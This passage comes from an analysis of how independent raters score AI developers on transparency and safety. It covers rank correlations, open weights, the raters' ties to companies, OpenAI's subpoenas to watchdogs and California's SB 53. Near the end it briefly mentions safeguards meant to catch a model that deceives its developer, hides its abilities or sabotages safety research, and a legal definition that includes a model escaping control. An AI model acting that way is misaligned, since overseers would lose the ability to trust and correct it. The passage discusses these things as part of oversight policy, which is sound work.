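A rank correlation summarises this in one number, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. Between the Transparency Index and SaferAI, Google's rank differs by two places and OpenAI's and Meta's by one each, so the squared differences add up to 6. Spearman's formula is 1 − 6S/(n(n² − 1)), where S is that sum and n is the number of companies. For these five companies, the correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. It is 0.8 for the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index, and 0.7 for SaferAI and the AI Safety Index.

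With only five companies, even correlations that look high prove very little. There are only 120 possible orders, and 14 of them correlate with a given ranking at 0.7 or higher. A random order would reach 0.7 about 12% of the time and 0.8 about 7% of the time.

Small differences in score also have a large effect on how closely the rankings agree. Meta was two percentage points ahead of Google DeepMind at SaferAI, and xAI was 0.07 points ahead of Meta in the AI Safety Index. If both pairs had been in the opposite order, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute would have produced identical rankings. Without Anthropic, which ranks first in every rating, the correlations between the rankings of the other four companies are only 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4.

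Comparing only two raters at a time allows more companies to be included. The Transparency Index and SaferAI's December study both cover Amazon, and adding it lowers their correlation to 0.54. The Transparency Index and the December AI Safety Index have seven companies in common, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and their correlation is 0.71. A random order would produce a correlation at least that high slightly less than one time in 20.

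The safest conclusion is that Anthropic does better than OpenAI on these measures. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough to score on every indicator where OpenAI did, except rewards for people who find flaws in a company's AI and the policy on keeping and deleting users' data. Only Anthropic scored on 13 other indicators, so a rater would have to give those two more weight than the 13 combined to reverse the order. SaferAI's evidence for the same order is much weaker, a gap of one or two percentage points.

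AI Lab Watch's scores from July 2025 put the five companies in the same order as the Transparency Index. That is surprising, because AI Lab Watch rates companies on preventing catastrophe, while the index mostly covers data, computing power and use. A likely explanation is that Stein-Perlman gave credit only for what he could find in public, so a secretive company did badly on both.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

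The ratings differ most on Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI gave DeepMind twice Meta's score in its first round in 2024, according to Semafor, but scored Meta higher in July 2025. Around that time, AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind about four times Meta's score.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, attribute this to what SaferAI counts. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring a model after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more phrases that leave the decision to the company, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also give credit for safety research and model cards, and DeepMind has published much more of both. DeepMind made the same point to *Time*, saying that SaferAI's report did not take all of its safety efforts into account.

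Stelling and colleagues reasonably conclude that the ratings complement one another, so the right rating depends on what a reader wants to know. SaferAI's result shows what Meta has promised but not how much safety work it does, and averaging it with a rating of that work would not measure either one.

### Shared criteria and evidence

The correlations would be stronger evidence if the raters had worked independently. The three rankings of five companies agree more closely than random rankings would 95% of the time, but that calculation assumes no rater influenced another.

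The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it builds on other projects. For the safety frameworks domain of its July 2026 index, it used SaferAI's criteria and drew on evidence from SaferAI. For existential safety, it used Stein-Perlman's list of companies' safety research. Two of the nine indicators under current harms are benchmarks from the Stanford centre that runs the Transparency Index. Percy Liang and Kevin Klyman, who work on that index, helped create one of the benchmarks.

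If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, SaferAI's material would inform a sixth of a company's grade and Stein-Perlman's list about another 4%. The institute left all the grading to its reviewers, so the grades may differ from other ratings based on the same evidence.

The reviewers' grades suggest that they often don't follow SaferAI's ratings. In December 2025 the reviewers graded safety frameworks on the same four dimensions as SaferAI. They gave Google DeepMind a C+, level with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta a D+, whereas SaferAI had put Meta slightly ahead of DeepMind. Removing the safety framework domain from the December grades also leaves the top three companies in the same order, with Meta and xAI tied behind them on letter grades. SaferAI's contribution therefore explains little of the agreement between ratings of these five companies.

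Overlapping questions probably matter more. A company earns credit on both the Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index for publishing its system prompts, its rules for model behaviour, its whistleblowing policy and its rewards for reporting flaws. All the raters also rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves, though SaferAI reads only the safety frameworks and the others also use model cards. A company that publishes little will therefore do badly with all of them, even if the raters never read each other's work.

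The Transparency Index is the most independent of the projects. The institute's July 2026 list of related work includes the index's 2023 and 2024 editions but not the 2025 one, so the 2025 scores probably did not influence the reviewers. Its correlation of 0.8 with the AI Safety Index is therefore better evidence of real agreement than the 0.7 between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI, although all three start from the companies' own documents.

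### The dispute over open weights

Raters' criteria conflict most clearly on open weights. Wan and colleagues award a point to a company that releases its flagship model's weights, because outsiders can then examine and run the model. Mistral, which came last in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-source work like its own. It argued that businesses using an open model can add the safety controls that suit them. It also said there was a risk in a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

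Mistral is right that the Future of Life Institute's standard favours closed models to some extent. None of the institute's indicators explicitly deducts marks for releasing weights, but one of the nine under current harms concerns whether a company stops people from disabling a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. A company that has released the weights can hardly do that. In its December 2025 index, the institute also advised Meta to take "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights".

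But the fine-tuning indicator is not why Mistral came last. If a reviewer weighted the nine indicators equally, full marks on that one would add at most 0.08 points to the overall score, and Mistral was 0.14 behind DeepSeek. Reviewers could have counted openness against Mistral in other ways, but it got an F for safety frameworks because it signed the Seoul commitments and has not published a framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose flagship models in the 2025 Transparency Index had open weights, both scored higher than Mistral.

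Stein-Perlman faced a similar objection when he launched AI Lab Watch in 2024. Dan Hendrycks complained that its deployment criteria seemed to penalise companies for open-sourcing their models, which he said was "not clearly bad right now". Another commenter at first thought Hendrycks was mistaken, but checked the criteria and called the problem a bug. The commenter thought a company with an excellent policy for assessing risk should not lose marks for releasing a model whose benefits outweigh the dangers. Stein-Perlman agreed that the criteria were flawed, but thought correcting them would not change any company's score.

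Supporters of open release have a strong argument that it helps scrutiny, since researchers can test an open model without the developer's permission, and the developer cannot quietly alter the copy they are testing. But the developer also cannot recall the copies if someone finds a dangerous use, and a skilled user can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. How much that matters depends on what the model can do. Releasing a model that adds little to what people can already look up carries little risk, whereas nobody could undo the release of one that helps novices make biological weapons. A rule that always adds or always removes a point for open release cannot reflect this difference. The 2024 commenter's proposal comes closer because it judges a release by the company's assessment of that model's risk.

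Open weights also reveal less than Mistral's argument implies. In the 2025 Transparency Index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, though all five released their flagships' weights. Anyone can run the last three companies' models without learning much about the data used to build them. Mistral's flagship in that edition, Mistral Medium 3, was available only as an online service, and the company earned none of the 34 upstream points.

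### What a score leaves out

**A company can earn points by describing a poor practice.** One Transparency Index indicator covers disclosure of how a company pays the people who produce its training data, where they live and what protections they have. A company that reported low pay and no protections would earn the point, while one that paid well but published nothing would not.

A company that starts training on users' interactions by default and explains this fully could gain points on the Transparency Index and lose them with the Future of Life Institute. The index has two indicators that reward companies for identifying such data and explaining how users learn about it, while the institute criticised Anthropic in December 2025 for moving towards this practice.

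**A careful company can score badly if it doesn't disclose its practices.** The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its method may undervalue things that are hard to observe, such as safety culture. SaferAI's ratings have the same weakness, since they give no credit for practices that a company leaves out of its framework.

**Outsiders cannot check many of the claims.** Outside testing helps only if the testers are free to report what they find. The institute's reviewers noted that Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay their outside testers, and that other companies disclose little about whether testers may publish their results.

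Scorers can also miss a breach by reading only the current version of a framework. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them in cybersecurity tests. xAI's final framework, published that August, no longer contained those thresholds.

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the Transparency Index's history, but the company appears in neither the AI Safety Index nor SaferAI's study. The institute that publishes the AI Safety Index chooses companies mostly by how capable their models are, and SaferAI chooses those with a published framework that meets the Seoul commitment. IBM's 95 is weak evidence of how it would score elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues checked the White House commitments, IBM met 53% of its duties. Six companies did better, and in the Transparency Index IBM had either scored far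 above them or never been compared with them.

Newer raters often assess the same few companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions an April 2026 assessment from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta varied in how closely they followed recommended practices for managing AI risk. Businesses that buy from smaller developers will often find no safety rating. Even when a developer has one, eWeek advises buyers to request current test results, independent testing and plans for handling incidents. That is sensible, because a grade for a whole company is weak evidence that one of its models is safe for a particular job.

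### How independent are the watchdogs?

The raters are outside the companies, but some have ties to them. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on the 2025 Transparency Index, began working at Google in October 2025, two months before publication. Wan and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, where they say that the team had already finalised the scores, that Klyman took no further part after that date, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. They do not say there when Klyman and Google began discussing the job. Google's score shows no obvious sign of favour. It fell by six points from 2024, compared with two for Amazon and five for Anthropic.

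The same researchers' search agent ran on an Anthropic model, although Anthropic was one of the companies under study. A model might search its own maker's site more thoroughly or describe what it found there more favorably. The published results give little reason to think this happened. The agent helped most on the downstream indicators, where its largest additions were for Alibaba (14 indicators) and Mistral (12). People also made all the scoring decisions. Repeating the search with another company's model would be a simple test for bias.

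The Future of Life Institute has a different kind of interest, since it campaigns for strict limits on AI development. Its president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that the December 2025 grades were poor because a lack of regulation had let competition outweigh safety. He may be right, but the grades don't establish this. Alibaba and DeepSeek work under more binding rules than their American rivals and got lower grades than most of them. By July 2026, Mistral, which is based in the European Union, was last. Those rules may cover different risks from the ones the reviewers care about most.

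Several of the institute's reviewers share its concerns, and six of the seven who graded companies in July 2026 had also done so in December 2025. This overlap makes the two editions easier to compare, but it also means both reflect the same outlook.

Companies also get credit for answering the institute's survey. With equal weights, that indicator is worth up to 0.07 points overall, as much as the one on the institute's superintelligence statement and enough to matter when scores are close. In December 2025 xAI answered the survey, Meta did not, and xAI finished 0.07 points ahead. In July 2026 Meta answered and xAI did not, but the survey alone cannot explain Meta's 0.67-point lead.

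Stein-Perlman had no funder to please when he ran AI Lab Watch, but he also had no institution to vouch for him. One reader complained that he didn't say on the site who he was or what his credentials were. Another commenter wrote that people concerned about extinction from AI are often accused of favouring Anthropic because of social ties, and thought the accusation had some merit. Such a bias could affect three of the four projects here, which focus on catastrophic risk and all rank Anthropic first. The Transparency Index offers a partial check, because its researchers ask mostly about other subjects and still put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, although only by five points over Google.

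## Do developers respond to being rated and watched?

Developers have responded to ratings mainly by answering raters' questions and publishing facts they had kept private. There is little evidence that ratings have changed how any of them builds or releases models. Some companies that were forthcoming in 2024 were less so a year later.

Some responses are much harder on a company than others. Filling in a questionnaire takes staff time. Disclosing a new fact may help a competitor or a plaintiff's lawyer. Changing a policy gives outsiders a new text to hold the company to, and changing a practice, for instance by running an extra safety test before each release, may delay a product. Raters can easily observe questionnaire answers because companies send them directly. Changes in practice matter most but are the hardest to see from outside.

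### What would have happened anyway

A company that acts soon after a bad rating may be responding to the rating, or to a customer, a lawsuit, a newspaper or a new law. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published poor ratings of xAI on 17 July 2025, and xAI published its final safety framework about five weeks later. But xAI had already promised the framework for May, and the Midas Project and several journalists had pointed out that it was late. Nobody outside xAI can say which of these pressures mattered, if any did.

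Researchers would normally compare rated companies with similar unrated ones, but that is hard here because raters pick the most prominent developers. Unrated companies are smaller and get less attention from the press and governments, so that attention could explain a difference between the two groups.

Two kinds of evidence are stronger than timing. The first is a disclosure in a document that exists only because a rater asked for it, and there are many examples. The second is a company publicly crediting a rating with a change to its policies or practices, which no developer appears to have done.

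Companies have mostly responded to change trackers and reporters with explanations. OpenAI, for example, gave its reasons for dropping its ban on military uses, and Anthropic said it still meant to honour the White House pledges. These answers are useful to the public, but OpenAI did not bring back its ban, and an explanation given after someone notices an edit is weak evidence that the company will make fewer such edits.

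### New disclosures in 2024

The best evidence of influence comes from the second edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in May 2024. For the first time, the researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Every company that had also been in the first edition disclosed something new. New information accounted for roughly half of the points earned by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer.

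The companies published these facts in reports written for the index, so the index clearly affected when and where they appeared. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* makes a slightly weaker claim, that the index "likely contributes" to the improvement.

According to Wan and colleagues, the new information mostly covered three subjects. Several companies disclosed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they had used for training. Several explained how their usage policies work and how they enforce them. Others stated that they had not used human labour to create training data, which is informative but very easy for a company to disclose.

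Some companies also set up internal procedures for deciding what to disclose to the 2024 edition of the index, and the researchers spent several months talking to employees about those decisions. These procedures could make later disclosures easier, because someone at the company has already found the figures and cleared them with the lawyers. They don't oblige the company to disclose anything the following year.

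In 2025, companies updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators after seeing their draft scores. That figure also counts clarifications and corrections, so it is not comparable with the 16.6.

Wan and colleagues credit the 2025 edition with new disclosures about how companies protect their model weights from theft. When Wang and colleagues checked the White House commitments, 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing about protecting weights by the end of 2024. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both cite security or secrecy as a reason for withholding other information.

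The comparison is less striking than it looks, because only six companies appear in both studies and the two teams applied different standards. Anthropic had another reason to describe its security in 2025, since it launched its first model under the ASL-3 standard that May. Wan and colleagues say "some" companies made new disclosures because of the index, but don't say which.

### Fewer reports in 2025

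The number of companies that wrote reports for the index fell from 14 in 2024 to seven the next year, even though the researchers contacted four more companies. All seven had also written one in 2024. Cohere, Adobe, Baidu and 01.AI were among those that declined, and Stability AI, which had taken part in 2024, did not reply. This drop suggests that the index's influence on companies did not last.

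Part of the drop happened because, for 2025, the researchers excluded developers that were not companies, such as the group behind BigCode, and those that had not released a model that year. Anthropic and DeepSeek refused to write reports but commented on the drafts the researchers wrote about them. Wan and colleagues say it is unclear whether Anthropic spent more or less effort on the index than in 2024.

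Several companies, including AI21 Labs, also stopped disclosing information they had given in 2024. Meta had reported training on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use without the number of chips. Amazon had said it would notify customers of a new version of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it replied that it did not publicly disclose how it handles versions of its Nova models, although its cloud service labels each model with a stage in its life cycle.

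These losses suggest that the influence fades because each report covers one flagship model. A company that launches a new flagship has to decide again whether to publish each fact, and its earlier disclosure doesn't oblige it to. A safety framework, by contrast, stays in force until the company replaces it.

### Avoiding the bottom without seeking the top

Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one. They base this on the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored, all of which finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. A very low score can produce embarrassing headlines, but few people would choose ChatGPT over a rival because OpenAI had published its water use.

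The earlier editions fit this idea fairly well. In 2023 the same five companies scored between 12 and 54, a range of 42 points that shrank to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Amazon rose from last place, with 12, to 41 and then stayed at about that level. Meta, which had led with 54, rose to 60 and then fell to 31 without any visible effort to keep its place.

However, the five companies may have similar scores because they are large, sell similar products and face similar lawsuits, and so independently decide to withhold the same things. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Meta matched each of the other four on fewer than 70, so its middling score comes from a different set of disclosures. A company also cannot aim precisely for the middle, because it has to answer before it knows how its rivals will score.

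The theory also doesn't explain the lowest-scoring companies. xAI, Midjourney and Mistral wrote no reports, and all three scored below 20. This was the first score for xAI and Midjourney, so a fourth edition would test whether a low score changes their behavior, as it may have changed Amazon's.

Wan and colleagues cite IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs as evidence that an index can improve companies' incentives. All three sell mainly to businesses, which could be a separate reason to disclose more, and IBM advertises its Granite models partly on trust, contrasting them with models trained on pirated data. But IBM was already selling to businesses in 2024, when it scored 64. Its score rose 31 points in a year, and its answers closely follow the researchers' examples, which suggests that the index at least affected how much IBM documented.

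### The AI Safety Index after a year

In July 2026 Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies had at first shown little or no interest in the institute's survey, but that more than half had now answered it. "It shows that they care," he said. He also claimed that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". That may be true, since a company has to pass a question about whistleblowing to someone who can answer it, but Tegmark runs the project and Axios quotes no example of a decision that changed.

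The five companies that answered the survey in 2026 had the five highest scores. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond and took the bottom four places, although xAI had answered the previous survey. Answering helps a company's grade because it gives reviewers more evidence, but the companies with the most to show are probably also the most willing to answer.

Most scores have changed little. Of the seven companies in both the July 2025 and July 2026 editions, six scored higher in the later one. Anthropic gained 0.02 points, DeepSeek 0.10, OpenAI 0.18, Google DeepMind 0.25, and Meta and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) 0.26 each, while xAI lost 0.58. Even the largest gain is less than one step on the grading scale. Only four of the six reviewers from July 2025 were still on the panel, so the change of reviewers may explain part of the gains.

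A more direct test is whether companies did what the Future of Life Institute asked. In the July 2025 edition, the institute listed improvements that it said would take relatively modest effort. The table shows whether companies made the ones that are easiest to check.

| Request in July 2025 | Company | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | Anthropic | Published |
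| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Not published |
| Strengthen the draft safety framework to match Anthropic's and OpenAI's efforts | xAI | Final version published; graded D, against B- for Anthropic and C+ for OpenAI |
| Publish the safety framework promised at Seoul | Z.ai | Not published |
| Publish a comprehensive safety framework | DeepSeek | Not published |
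| Publish a first concrete plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | All seven companies | No explicit strategy, according to the reviewers |

Counting each company separately, the institute made 14 of these requests. Only Anthropic clearly met one, and xAI partly met another.

Meta's improvement is harder to attribute to the ratings. Meta raised its grade by publishing a more detailed safety framework, but the Future of Life Institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

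### Whistleblowing policies

OpenAI was the only company in the July 2025 index to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. The institute says that OpenAI did so only after news reports had revealed its highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which barred people from criticising the company. Those reports began in May 2024, seven months before the first edition of the index, so the credit for the policy's publication belongs mainly to the reporters and the former employees who spoke to them, rather than to the raters.

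Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is a better candidate for a response to being rated. The institute asked Anthropic to match OpenAI by publishing one, and Anthropic did so within a year. But Anthropic also had other reasons to publish, because California passed a law in September 2025 that protects whistleblowers at AI developers, and OpenAI had already published its policy without obvious harm. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI received the same advice from the institute and had not followed it a year later, so the request alone was evidently not enough.

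An index may still have made a difference here by keeping attention on the subject. Newspapers stopped covering OpenAI's clauses, but the institute kept asking every company about its policy and published the answers. A before-and-after comparison is unlikely to detect that kind of influence.

### Praise that did not last

In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on biological risk, and for not training its models on users' data. By December 2025 it had criticised Anthropic for moving towards training on users' interactions by default. By July 2026 no company had run a human trial on biological risk with its current flagship model.

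Anthropic's overall score hardly changed, from 2.64 to 2.67 to 2.66, and the company ranked first each time. A company can drop a practice that the reviewers admired and make up for it in another domain. Anthropic probably had commercial reasons for using the data, and a company may not have time between releases to run a trial with human participants. Losing a fraction of a grade matters little compared with these pressures.

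### What happened when an agency rated polluters

Researchers have studied ratings for longer in other industries, where they have many more companies to compare. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied environmental ratings that investors use to find socially responsible companies and avoid irresponsible ones. They expected poorly rated companies to respond most, especially those that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving.

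Chatterji and Toffel faced the same problem as anyone studying AI developers, because a heavy polluter that cleaned up after a poor rating might have done so anyway. The rating agency had expanded the scope of its ratings, so many companies received their first rating because of the agency's decision and not because of anything they had done. Chatterji and Toffel used this as a natural experiment, in which events sort companies into groups almost as a researcher would, and compared how companies with a poor first rating behaved afterwards with how the others did.

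An earlier draft, *Shamed and Able*, covers more than 650 American companies. As the researchers predicted, companies that received poor ratings improved more than the others, and those that could improve at low cost improved most.

*Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) summarises a later study of some of the first ratings issued by KLD, a pioneering ESG rating agency, in the early 1990s. The study found that companies with favourable ratings went on to perform worse. If poor ratings lead companies to improve and good ratings lead them to make less effort, ratings may narrow the gap between companies without raising the average much. Anthropic's retreat from two practices that the institute had praised resembles this pattern, though one company's behaviour isn't enough to establish it.

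Ratings can also affect companies that nobody has rated. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* describes research in which companies often cut their emissions when more of their peers were rated. The effect varied with the company's own rating, if it had one, and often with the competition and regulation it faced. An AI index that covers nine or 13 companies may therefore influence smaller developers too, but nobody has measured this.

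The first two editions of the Transparency Index roughly fit Chatterji and Toffel's result. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, the three lowest scorers in 2023 made the largest gains in 2024. AI21 Labs gained more than 40 points, Amazon 29 and Anthropic 15, while Google gained seven, Meta six and OpenAI one. Disclosing facts already on file also costs a company very little. But companies with low scores had more points left to gain, and the researchers changed their method between the editions by inviting companies to write reports. These gains are therefore much weaker evidence than a natural experiment.

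The comparison has limits that go beyond the number of companies:

- **Outcomes.** American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government since the late 1980s, so researchers can measure pollution without relying on the rater. AI developers' safety has no equivalent measure. An improved rating may only mean that a company has written a better document.
- **Audience.** The environmental ratings were made for investors, who could sell a company's shares. Some of the largest AI developers were private companies during the period these indexes cover, and there is little sign that their investors or customers act on the grades.
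- **Cost.** A factory can often copy a known way to cut pollution. Nobody yet knows how to do some of what the AI raters ask for, such as controlling AI more capable than people, so a poor grade cannot prompt a cheap fix.

Under Chatterji and Toffel's theory, AI companies should respond to ratings where improvement is cheap and somebody important is watching. This fits the new disclosures in 2024 and the lack of change on existential safety. The theory also suggests that raters would have more influence if large customers or investors used their scores.

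### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, legal demands for documents or testimony, on nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits were subpoenaed. Two of them, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute, track or rate AI developers.

The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, a co-founder who was trying to stop the company from becoming for-profit. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, reported that a process server came to Tyler Johnston's home on 19 August while he was travelling. Johnston, the founder and at the time the only employee of the Midas Project, then received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for the organisation and one for himself.

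OpenAI asked who had funded the Midas Project, when, and how much they had given. It also asked for all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. According to Futurism, Johnston later said the questions extended to every former employee, congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to. He told Field he did not mind OpenAI asking whether Musk had funded him, but said the group had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year.

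Max Tegmark received a subpoena in August, and the institute received one on 2 October. Encode, a group that had worked on California's Senate Bill 53, was asked for its communications about the bill and its "potential impact on OpenAI".

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as routine fact-finding, according to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*. He said that Encode had filed a brief in the Musk case opposing OpenAI's restructuring, and that the other groups also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, he said the aim was to find conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that having a sheriff's deputy deliver the papers was standard procedure.

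His explanation covers some of the requests better than others. A company being sued by a competitor has a legitimate interest in whether that competitor is paying its critics. Asking this about the Future of Life Institute made some sense, because Musk had given it $10 million in 2015. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed a small nonprofit's correspondence about a state safety bill or its complete list of donors. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the links to Musk looked speculative and that the requests would have a chilling effect. He thought OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal costs.

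Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, also had doubts, writing publicly that "this doesn't seem great". In August the judge handling the dispute over evidence expressed concern about how much OpenAI was seeking. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the court blocked further inquiries into Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy OpenAI and any part Meta had played in it. OpenAI later won the case at trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), but that does not settle whether the subpoenas were reasonable.

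OpenAI probably subpoenaed the groups because of their campaigns, not their scores. The Midas Project had helped publish a 50-page report on OpenAI's history and had organised an open letter about the restructuring that drew more than 10,000 signatures. Most of the other recipients, such as the San Francisco Foundation, do not rate AI companies. OpenAI also kept cooperating with raters. It wrote a report for the Transparency Index that same summer, and the following spring it answered the institute's survey, although it had subpoenaed both the institute and its president.

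A small watchdog faces much the same burden whatever the motive. By October 2025 Johnston had avoided handing over everything OpenAI wanted, but every insurer he approached for legal cover had turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The Midas Project's report on OpenAI also drew on confidential conversations with former employees. People may be less willing to talk to a watchdog if they think the company could obtain their names.

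Both projects continued after the subpoenas. The Midas Project was still logging policy violations in 2026, and the institute has published two more editions of its index. But the subpoenas created a conflict of interest for the institute, which now grades a company that has taken legal action against it. One of the institute's reviewers, Sneha Revanur, also leads Encode. There is no sign of retaliation in OpenAI's score, which rose from 2.10 in July 2025 to 2.31 that December, in the first edition after the subpoenas, and was 2.28 in July 2026.

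## What changes when disclosure becomes a legal duty?

A watchdog can embarrass a company that breaks a voluntary promise, but if the promise has legal force, a government can also fine the company. California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has set duties for general-purpose models, its term for foundation models, since August 2025. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028.

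| Law | Applies from | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |

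### What California requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These companies must do the following:

- **Publish a safety framework and comply with it.** The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally.
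- **Explain changes.** The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- **Report on each new model.** By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, the company must publish basic facts such as the intended uses. It must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.
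- **Avoid misleading the public.** The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control.

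Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. Late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of internal-use risks confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold.

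### When an edit can be a breach

Under SB 53, a change tracker's saved copies of a company's framework can become evidence. If two copies differ and the company did not publish a justification within 30 days of the change, it may have broken the law, even if the change was sensible.

A lot depends on which changes count as material, and the law does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Two edits from 2025, before the law took effect, show why this matters. Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard and called this a minor revision, although it changed which attackers the company had to stop. OpenAI narrowed its testing of fine-tuned models without mentioning this in its change log. Both edits look material, but a company could argue otherwise, and it makes the first judgement itself.

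It is also unclear how detailed a justification has to be. OpenAI gave general reasons for its 2025 rewrite and explained several of the changes. A court would have to decide whether that justifies a change OpenAI did not explain.

A company has up to 30 days after loosening a safeguard to publish its reasons, so it can release a model under the looser rule before outsiders have time to object.

The duty to explain changes also covers only the framework, so it would not have applied when OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses or when Google dropped its pledge on weapons. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with California's law, so it could argue that it has no duty to explain changes to its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. The ban on misleading statements is broader, covering anything a developer publishes about how it manages catastrophic risk.

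A legal deadline makes late model cards easier to check. In 2025 Google published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days after releasing the model. Today a watchdog could call that delay a violation if the model were above the computing threshold, because the law requires the report no later than the release. Google might still rely on its "experimental" label, since the law exempts a release made primarily to develop or evaluate a model. That would be hard to argue for a model that anyone could use for free.

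### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public test of SB 53 came in February 2026, about a week after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own Preparedness Framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). SB 53 made this an allegation of illegal conduct, whereas before 2026 it would have been a complaint about a broken promise.

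The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about when OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring them for any model with "High" cybersecurity ability. OpenAI calls the wording ambiguous and says they are required only when that ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

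OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations (indirect tests), and that the company's internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity and "activating the associated safeguards", but that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. OpenAI might therefore argue that it was acting out of caution and that the framework did not yet require anything, though that would not explain why it activated only some of the safeguards for High models.

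The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Neither group is neutral, since Encode had worked on SB 53 and OpenAI had subpoenaed both groups the previous year.

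OpenAI's reading is possible, but the Midas Project has the stronger argument about timing. SB 53 lets a company change its framework at any time if it publishes the change and a reason. OpenAI could have added the words about autonomy before the release. Instead it explained them in a report about one model, and in September it was still linking to the April 2025 version of the framework.

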